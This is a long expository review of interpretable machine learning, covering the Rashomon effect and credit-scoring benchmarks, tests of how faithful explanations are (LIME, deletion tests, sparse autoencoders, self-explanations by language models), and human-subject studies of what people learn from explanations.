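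The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported more by experiments than by proofs. Another weakness is that "simpler" here means simpler than before, so cutting an ensemble from 500 trees to 200 would count, even though 200 trees are still too many for a person to read. There is also less reason to simplify as the dataset grows. With a million cases instead of 1,000, the typical error of measurement in the example falls from 1.4 points to 0.04, and a lender with that many records could detect complicated patterns despite the noise.

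In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses this theory to dispute Breiman's 2001 claim that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. Breiman called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin replies that a large Rashomon effect makes the dilemma disappear, and that Breiman saw a dilemma because the simple models of the time were weak. Linear models can't represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off. CART, Breiman's 1984 tree algorithm, chooses splits by rules of thumb without optimising the whole tree, so its failure to find an accurate small tree doesn't show that none exists.

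Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's commentators, had already reported a counterexample. Hoadley designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, and he found that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman considered this result an exception.

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. Labeling a chair in a photograph isn't noisy, because the right label is always "chair", and complex neural networks dominate such tasks in vision and language. On noisy problems, Rudin writes, these networks "haven't made a dent" because they can't. This claim goes beyond the theory, under which a large advantage for complex models is less likely but still possible. Simple models can also work well on problems without noise. For example, almost any method can read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, because the classes are far apart.

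### Accuracy on credit data and larger benchmarks

The most detailed credit example comes from Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. FICO, as Fair Isaac is now known, had released a dataset of loan applicants with 23 features for a competition on explaining black boxes. The organisers thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate on it. These are average accuracies over ten test sets, with margins of roughly two to three points:

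| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the errors of those before it) | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

The last model, which is interpretable, combines several small scores, each for one category of credit history. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%, and the search for it took 8.1 seconds. So did a sparse generalized additive model, which has the form

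$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each $f_j$ can be a curve or a series of steps, so a reader can look up the points for each feature and add them. This model used 11 features.

The FICO results are strong evidence against a trade-off on that dataset. But Rudin and colleagues describe its applicants as an unusually difficult group to predict, and according to their theory, simple models should do well in such cases. Broader comparisons are needed to show how far the result extends.

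*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by David Hand that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a public collection of datasets. A lender might still care about the remaining difference. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models compete with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, and boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tabular data.

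However, the boosted trees that win on accuracy are usually not simple models. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) points out that top accuracy usually takes a large ensemble. People can read each tree but struggle to follow what the trees do together.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared interpretable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the ranking was fairly stable, led by explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. In yes-or-no classification, which includes lending decisions, no method led consistently, and the properties of a dataset didn't reliably predict which would win, so a bank would have to try several. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how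 much accuracy is lost by using the best simple method.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum made that comparison in October 2026 in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, which introduces a method that ends in a linear formula for each case. Over 386 classification tests, the method trailed TabICLv2, a large pretrained neural network for tables, by an average of 1.1 percentage points. It beat CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, in 266 of the tests (69%).

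But the method relies on a neural network, TabICLv2. It first fits one linear model for all applicants to the network's predictions. For each new applicant, it then uses the network's internal representations to find similar past applicants, and fits a linear correction to the errors on those cases. The applicant can see exactly how each feature contributed to her score, but not why the method matched her with those past applicants, and another applicant may get a different formula. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't explain how features affect the choice of similar applicants or the fitting of the coefficients. The explanation is completely faithful to the final calculation, but much of the complexity remains in the steps that produce the formula.

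### Where simple models fall short

A readable rule about raw inputs is rarely useful for images and text. For example, you can't tell from any single pixel whether an image contains a chair. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy. This is a weaker standard than requiring a model that a person could work through by hand. Rudin and colleagues also allow exceptions where a model is always right, where nobody needs a reason, or where building an interpretable model is impractical.

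On tabular data, even a simple type of model can be too large to interpret. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple", and notes that even fairly simple models are hard to interpret when there are more than two classes. Rudin and colleagues cite a theorem that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree, which could be far too large to read. Rudin's standard is that the model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

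A short model can also have obscure inputs. One of the FICO features, "ExternalRiskEstimate", is itself a risk estimate from outside the model. A three-line rule that uses it would be perfectly faithful, but an applicant would still have to ask how the estimate was calculated. Data preparation can also make an input obscure by changing its units or meaning.

Simple models also take more work to build, because finding the best small model is a hard computational problem and choosing meaningful features takes expertise. Rudin adds that companies can profit from keeping a model secret. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

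### Explaining a model already in use

The trade-off remains for someone who has to explain a model the bank has already chosen, as Rudin and colleagues say. A fixed model normally gives the same applicant the same answer every time, so a surrogate has to match outputs that contain no noise, and the argument from noise no longer applies.

In the earlier majority vote, the one-question tree disagreed with the bank's model on two of the eight possible kinds of applicant. Suppose all eight kinds are equally common, applicants of those two kinds repay half the time, and the prediction both models make for the other six is right 80% of the time. Each model is then right in 72.5% of cases. The tree could replace the bank's model with no loss of accuracy, but as a description of that model it is wrong about a quarter of applicants.

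Equally accurate models can also rely on different features. On the FICO data, scrambling the external risk estimate increased the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive risk model's by only 1%. If the bank had used the boosted trees to refuse somebody, an explanation based on the additive model could be wrong.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that deep explanations of complex models are faithful but too complicated for most users, while superficial ones are understandable but unfaithful or incomplete. They call this the "deep-superficial paradox" and exempt models that are interpretable from the start, which is consistent with Rudin's position.

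Afroogh and colleagues define a black box as a model that people can't interpret, and say that if a surrogate were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box. Given those definitions, no understandable surrogate for a black box can be completely faithful, but one could still match it on 99% of decisions, so "paradox" is too strong a word for what they show. They would rather have experts test and certify a system's outputs than explain its workings to users. A loan applicant could learn from such a certificate that the bank's model predicts repayment well, but not why she was refused.

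## Computer tests of how faithful explanations are

A bank that explains a refusal needs to check that the explanation fits its model, and the cheapest checks need only a computer. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use measures for such checks, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They arranged the groups under seven qualities of a good explanation, including fidelity, plausibility, coverage and parsimony (their word for simplicity). Earlier reviews used other lists, and some split fidelity into completeness and soundness.

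In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the formulas that papers use to define properties of explanations. What one paper called "robustness" another could call "stability" or even "fidelity", so two papers that both report high fidelity may have measured different things. Subhash and colleagues reduced the properties to four and noted that two of them, faithfulness and complexity, are often in tension. Which errors matter depends on the reader. A loan applicant who acts on a listed feature needs that feature to affect the decision, while a scientist looking for leads may accept a longer list that includes some false leads.

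It is hard to test whether an explanation is faithful because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "bird" and a heat map highlights the background. The heat map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier relies on the background. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that we can't tell which by looking at the picture.

### Agreement with the model

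The simplest test of a surrogate measures how often its outputs match the target model's, or the average squared difference between them if the outputs are numbers. The score depends on which inputs the tester chooses, and a surrogate with a good average score can still be wrong on the case being explained.

The bank's model takes the majority vote of three conditions. It gives applicant 110 a score of 1, but the best linear formula for the model gives her 0.75. Forcing the formula to give her exactly 1 would raise its average squared error over all eight inputs from 0.0625 to 0.078. A test of average agreement therefore ranks the formula that gets her score wrong above the one that gets it right.

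Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found this problem throughout their tests of LIME. They trained neural networks on 16 datasets and explained ten predictions from each, using five features per explanation and 5,000 altered copies of each input. They compared LIME with two methods of their own, which must reproduce the explained prediction exactly. LIME's formula failed to match the prediction in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 yes-or-no cases, where the possible answers were −1 and 1, it was off by more than 1, an error large enough to point to the wrong answer.

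Yet LIME often had the better fidelity score. On the COMPAS data, its average error was 0.094, compared with 0.104 for the more exact of the new methods. LIME's advantage grew as its prediction got further from the right one (correlation 0.92) and vanished when the two were close.

Koriche and colleagues also measured "relevance error". Suppose an explanation attributes an approval to an income of at least $65,000 and a low debt ratio. Its relevance error is the share of applicants meeting both conditions whom the model would refuse. For a linear formula, the error is measured over inputs that get the same score as the applicant. LIME did worse than the more exact method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. On credit approvals, its error was 0.043, against 0.007 for the more exact method. The comparison favours the new methods because LIME's designers did not aim to minimise this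 error, but it shows that an explanation with a better fidelity score can still give a worse account of the case at hand.

The same experiments show how much fidelity is lost by keeping explanations short. On the credit approval data, explanations with five features had an average error of 0.107, compared with 0.090 when there was no limit on the number of features. On a cancer drug dataset with 1,652 features, the errors were 0.018 and 0.003, but the explanations without a limit used about 1,413 features each. Koriche and colleagues also raised the limit from one feature to eight on four datasets. Relevance error fell steadily for their own methods. On COMPAS, LIME's error did not, and at eight features it was roughly four times as high as theirs.

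People often read a local explanation as a rule that would apply to others like them. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, tested explanations as rules of this kind on three credit datasets. They first trained a model made of short rules for refusing applicants. They call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of one of those rules, with or without extra conditions. If the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, then "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" is faithful, because the model refuses everyone who fits that description.

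The researchers then used the explanations to predict decisions on new applicants. A false positive is an applicant who fits an explanation for refusal but whom the model would approve.

| False positive rate | FICO | German credit | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, used as rules | 19.78% | 15.71% | 3.33% |
| Partial rules from the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the definition, so they confirm only that the software works. LIME's figures are more informative, although Zhong and colleagues had to convert its output into rules. An applicant who relied on one of these rules to tell a friend "they refuse people with these features" would sometimes be wrong.

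This test also doesn't measure how informative an explanation is, because an explanation can always avoid false positives by covering fewer people. "The bank refuses people with exactly your credit history" would pass, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Zhong and colleagues wanted lenders to be able to explain refusals without giving away their models, so their method adds conditions to make each explanation cover as few other applicants as possible. The longer explanations are no less faithful, but the reader learns less about the model.

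### Deleting and inserting features

For feature attributions, researchers alter the input instead. The deletion test goes like this:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline value, such as zero or the average, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue down the ranking until none are left.
4. Average the outputs, including the original one. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the average is low.

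The insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores them in order, so a good ranking gives a high average.

In the earlier example of applicant 110, let approval count as 1 and refusal as 0, with an applicant who meets no conditions as the baseline. A ranking that puts the two conditions she meets first gives deletion outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.25. A ranking that puts the third condition first gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5. The insertion averages are 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, so the right ranking scores better on both tests. But if the baseline is an applicant who meets all three conditions, the model approves every altered version, and the two rankings score the same on both tests.

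Subhash and colleagues describe a related way to derive a prediction from an attribution. Let $S$ be the set of features the explanation keeps, and let $x_S$ be the input with those features unchanged and the rest reset to the baseline. The tester compares $f(x_S)$ with $f(x)$. Repeating this with larger sets shows how fidelity changes with the length of the explanation, at least for that baseline.

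The best-known flaw of these tests is that the altered inputs may be unlike any real data. If a tester changes a 60-year-old applicant's age to 35 but leaves her 30 years of employment, the model scores somebody who couldn't exist. Its training data included no such person, so its output may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. Using random replacement values avoids having to choose a single baseline, but it can produce impossible people too. The choice of replacement can also determine which method scores best, as Han and colleagues found when they compared zeros with random noise.

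### Planting the answer

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model they built themselves, because they know which features it uses. For example, they can write a rule that uses only balance and income, run the method on it, and check whether the method names those two features and leaves out age.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes an experiment of this kind by Guidotti. Methods that produce rules failed to recover all the features in the planted conditions as the number of features grew. Methods that score features overlooked some relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. Stefanowski takes these results as a warning against relying on high fidelity scores alone.

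The weakness of planted answers is that a rule somebody can write down is usually much simpler than the models that need explaining. A tester could instead plant the rule in a dataset and train a network on it, but the network might learn something else. If nearly everyone with a high balance also has a high income, the network could predict well from income alone. An explanation that named only income would then describe the network correctly, but the tester would mark it wrong.

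### Simplified stand-ins for language models

A language model uses a series of layers to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers try to understand these layers by replacing some of their contents with simpler versions. The result is a kind of surrogate that keeps much of the original model.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about this approach in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models on sequences of brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the right opening one. The models' attention mechanism determines which earlier brackets affect each prediction. Friedman and colleagues simplified the numbers behind this mechanism, for example by compressing them to a few dimensions, and checked whether the predictions stayed the same.

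With only four dimensions, the simplified model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so somebody who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original. Another simplification made each prediction attend to a single earlier bracket. It did slightly better than the original when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so somebody who studied only that version would have overestimated the original.

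Friedman and colleagues saw similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger for predictions that needed a precise rule, such as matching brackets, than for those where many nearby clues helped. High agreement on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence of agreement on new ones, which are often why people want an explanation.

Much of the later work uses sparse autoencoders. A layer's activations are the numbers it passes on, and a single one may respond to many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment, in the hope that each will have one recognisable meaning. In the form given by *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the activations $x$ become features $f$, and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

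$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that, for example, turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on non-zero features, which is the same kind of sum as LIME's objective.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) measured the resulting trade-off on Pythia-160M, a small open model. Raising the weight on the penalty from 0.4 to 1.8 cut the average number of active features from about 160 to about 23. The reconstruction then captured 0.53 of the variation in the activations, down from 0.75.

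A reconstruction that captures more of the variation in a model's activations does not necessarily preserve more of what the model needs. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both the variation captured and "loss recovered", a score that is 1 if the reconstruction makes predictions no worse and 0 if it makes them as bad as setting the activations to zero does.

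Scores tend to be high because the baseline is wiping out a layer's activations, which can ruin a model and so is easy to beat. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of about 0.94 to 0.98, but its autoencoders have more than 1,000 features active at a time, which is a lot for anyone to read. Some of those trained on a hundredth of the data scored as well as one trained on all of it, but the paper warns that autoencoders that behave alike need not contain the same features. If two training runs produce different lists of features and both preserve the model's behaviour, a good score can't show which list describes the model.

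A transcoder approximates the calculation done by an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, whereas an autoencoder only reproduces a calculation's result. Researchers replace every MLP with a transcoder to build a "replacement model", which they use to trace how features lead to an output.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two ways of running such a model. In the first, used to analyse a single prompt, researchers keep the original model's attention patterns and add corrections for the transcoders' errors. The replacement can then match the original's activations exactly, but this doesn't test the features, because the corrections supply whatever the features missed. In the second, researchers rely entirely on the transcoders' reconstructions, and the replacement picks the same most likely next token as the original on only about 50% of prompts from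 the Pile, a large collection of text.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher agreement of 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, measured on small sets of 50 prompts. The original models, transcoders and prompts all differ from those behind the 50% figure, so the gap doesn't show that one kind of stand-in is better, but it does show that an agreement score means little without its test conditions.

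Small disagreements also add up in longer texts. If a stand-in chose the same token 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would reproduce a 32-token passage only about half the time. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) tested this by taking the first four words of 512 texts, having the original model write the next 32 tokens, and counting how many continuations stayed identical after a sparse layer replaced one of the model's own. The paper's new design preserved far more continuations than competing designs. The test is strict because even a harmless synonym counts as a failure.

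Better reconstruction doesn't always bring better agreement. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built an alternative stand-in by keeping only the most active neurons in the original model's MLPs, about 50 for each token, and training a small correction to the result. This version reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's final probabilities closer to the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

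The neurons matched the model's outputs better than the transcoder did, but they were harder to interpret in places. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. A neuron's strongest responses were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mixed several meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features closely track single neurons, and that only these features reappeared reliably when they repeated the training.

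### Explanations that language models write

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and the length of these explanations is easy to change. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models by inserting a word into a question and running each model again. If the answer changed, a faithful explanation should mention the new word.

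In one case, a model had to judge whether a text about a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. It first answered, with near certainty, that the text left this open. After the researchers described a building in the text as "greyish", the model switched to "yes" with 94% probability. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour of the building.

The simplest score for this test is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time, so Siegel and colleagues also looked at how often explanations mention words that made no difference. When they asked a model for comprehensive explanations instead of concise ones, it mentioned more of the influential words, but also more of the irrelevant ones.

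Another score, the correlation between a word's influence and its being mentioned, can't reward mere repetition. But it tends to favour short explanations, because few inserted words matter. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of a model with 72 billion parameters. At that rate, 14 of 1,000 inserted words matter. Suppose concise explanations mention 7 of the 14 and 5% of the rest, while comprehensive ones mention 12 of the 14 and 30% of the rest. The concise explanations score higher, about 0.23 compared with 0.14, even though they leave out half of the words that matter.

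Siegel and colleagues proposed a single score that covers several explanation lengths. They asked each model for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", plotted the two rates of mentions for each length, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect. Larger models in each family scored higher. Like the deletion test, this test suffers from unnatural inputs, because random insertions usually make odd sentences, so the researchers kept only the most natural 5%.

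Another approach is to lengthen an explanation only until it works. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, had one copy of a language model describe a formula in words and another copy try to recover the formula from the description. The explanation passed if the recovered formula gave nearly the same results as the original on 200 random inputs. If it failed, the first copy wrote a more detailed explanation, up to a fifth level that went through the formula term by term.

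Of 250 runs, 84% passed. About two thirds of the successful explanations came from the two briefest levels, and 16% from the two most detailed. Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and repeated attempts at the same formula often needed different levels. For one dataset, 90% of the explanations passed even though the formulas predicted the data poorly, which again shows that fidelity is separate from accuracy.

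The pass rate probably overstates how good the explanations are. When the second copy failed, it could try again using its wrong formula and the size of the error, information the explanation didn't contain. The formulas were also short, with at most 17 symbols, and a description that works for a computer may not help a person.

Most models have no formula to recover, but an observer can still try to predict their answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced:

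1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient with a given description has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features.
3. A different language model, the observer, predicts what the first model will answer for the new patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

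Using real records avoids impossible patients. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of the shortfall came from models that answer the same question differently on different occasions. For one of them, even perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have given a score of only 78%.

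About 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The average score was 6% on such dilemmas and 43% on questions about diabetes. None of these tasks gave the models a clear reason to hide how they decide, so the scores may not apply to tasks that do.

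An explanation might help an observer because it is sensible, without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five model families, which suggests that models have some information about their own workings that outsiders lack. But the advantage was only 2 to 4 percentage points. The unrelated models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the original scores, so a model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide most of what helped the observers.

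## Experiments on what people learn from explanations

Mayne and colleagues used language models as the observers in their prediction test. When the observers are people, the result also depends on what they notice, what they already know and how long they are willing to read. An explanation can therefore be faithful without helping the people who read it.

### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

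An explanation can misdescribe a model by including something false or by leaving something out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied these faults separately. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). If the bank's model uses both balance and income, "we look only at your balance" is unsound, while "your low balance counted against you" is sound but incomplete.

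The researchers built a music recommender that found artists by looking at what similar listeners played, then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. They recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each participant listened to up to eight recommended songs, with printed explanations to refer to, and after each song told a researcher why they thought the system had picked it.

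The researchers varied soundness by changing the sheet that explained the choice of song. The soundest version showed a sample of the real trees, a less sound version showed one tree fitted to imitate all 100, and the least sound showed a tree with a single question, for example about loudness. They varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and by including or leaving out a confidence figure and a flowchart of the whole process.

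They scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements about the system from correct ones, then converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores, and mostly high trust |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores |
| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the least trust |

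Completeness seemed to matter most, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to strike the best balance. People with the more complete explanations correctly named an average of 5.5 features that the system used, against 4.3 for the others, and wrongly named 4.6 that it didn't use, against 6.3. Soundness had a drawback, because the sheets showing real trees were complicated. People who received them looked at the flowchart about half as often as people with the one-question tree, and expressed more uncertainty.

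These results are only suggestive, since each group had four or five people. The score also favours people given more true facts to repeat, and it doesn't measure whether participants could predict the next song. The most sound sheets were also the hardest to read, so the design can't separate the effects of soundness and difficulty.

In every group, each participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one of the sheets listed everything it used.

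### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) kept fidelity perfect and varied only the complexity of the explanations. They wrote sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and presented the rules as a machine-learning system's reasoning. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong.

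The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. They excluded those who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes over a single question, which left 367. The table shows how much longer people who answered correctly took with each addition.

| Addition to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One newly defined concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
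| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either setting. Adding new concepts slowed people the most. For example, a bank could define "secure" as "income above $50,000 or balance above $10,000" and use that word throughout its rules, or write out the condition each time. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the condition. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, and they suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

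A count of rules or tree levels does not measure this difficulty. Lage and colleagues also point out that designers of such rule sets had worked on reducing overlap between rules. This amounts to reducing repetition, which was the kind of complexity that mattered least.

None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits. The main experiments therefore can't show how well a hurried reader would do, and they provide little evidence about the many recruits who failed the practice questions.

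### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added the results.

Of the 1,250 participants in the first experiment, 998 saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The other 252 had no model. On the ordinary test apartments, both models gave the same predictions after rounding, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how it was presented. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

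People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. Lage and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer rules slowed people down but didn't make them less accurate. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A reader of if-then rules can search for the line that applies, whereas a reader of the eight-feature formula has to combine eight numbers.

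The result is harder to reconcile with the music study, in which the people who received the most information did best. The extra information included a flowchart of the process, not just more coefficients. A researcher also kept asking participants to explain the system, in sessions of up to two hours, and the score measured description instead of calculation. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

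Being able to predict the two-feature model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, their estimates differed from its predictions about as much as other participants' estimates differed from those of an eight-feature model whose formula was hidden. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions.

Seeing the formula also made one large mistake harder to catch. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

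In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, the harm did not appear. Participants had estimated every price before they saw the model, and saw their own estimate again when they revised it. In the fourth, 800 people saw only two-feature models and no longer had to guess the model's prediction. The harm returned for those who received no warning, but not for those who saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

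Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. The effect of the warning fits this account. But seeing how the formula reached a high price may also have made the price look justified, and the warning would have undermined that impression too. Both accounts support the researchers' suggestion that people should make their own estimate before seeing the model's.

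The researchers could see from the same formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment that exposed the mistake. Seeing the formula therefore helped an analyst looking for weak points but hindered lay users pricing a single apartment. The experiments covered only lay users, one simple kind of model and one kind of mistake, so loan officers might do better. The three-bathroom apartment was invented and had no true price, so the researchers could measure only how far people moved from the model's price.

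### How much error readers can tolerate

In the rule and apartment experiments, the explanation was the model itself, so its simplicity varied but its fidelity did not. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead varied fidelity and kept the explanations equally simple to look at.

The researchers showed 200 people in the UK and US, all with at least a bachelor's degree, wiggly curves made of 200 points. Each curve contained a 30-point stretch with an added peak, which made it "Class A", or an added valley, which made it "Class B". Random wiggles of similar size hid the peak or valley, and a coloured heat map showed which parts of the curve an AI had supposedly used. No real AI was involved, so they knew exactly where the highlighting belonged.

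Each participant saw heat maps of only one quality level, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area on the correct stretch of the curve and the rest beside it. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | People who described the real pattern |
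|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%. It was only 1.9 points lower at 55% than at 70%, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold below which more errors make little difference.

But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. The results could therefore reflect a steady decline that stops once people are guessing.

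The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so a small error in the heat map could have been harmless or quite damaging. The result also doesn't support explanation methods with a fidelity score of 85%, because researchers usually measure fidelity with deletion tests and agreement scores, not overlap with a known region.

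Of the 51 people given a perfect (100%) heat map, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Nobody in the two groups with the least accurate heat maps got that many right. Errors in the heat map thus reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, instead of making everyone slightly worse. The experiment had no group without a heat map, so it can't show whether the poor ones were useless or misleading.

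People can also fail to notice harmful errors in an explanation. At 70% correctness, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. In the groups with imperfect heat maps, participants' ratings of their own understanding had little or no correlation with how well they predicted.

Some of Kulesza and colleagues' participants noticed that their explanations were poor. One was puzzled that the sheet repeatedly listed loudness and never energy or anything else. Music listeners have their own ideas about why somebody might like a song, which people don't have about an abstract curve. Even so, the listeners could not identify the kind of fault. Those given unsound but complete explanations also rated those explanations low on completeness.

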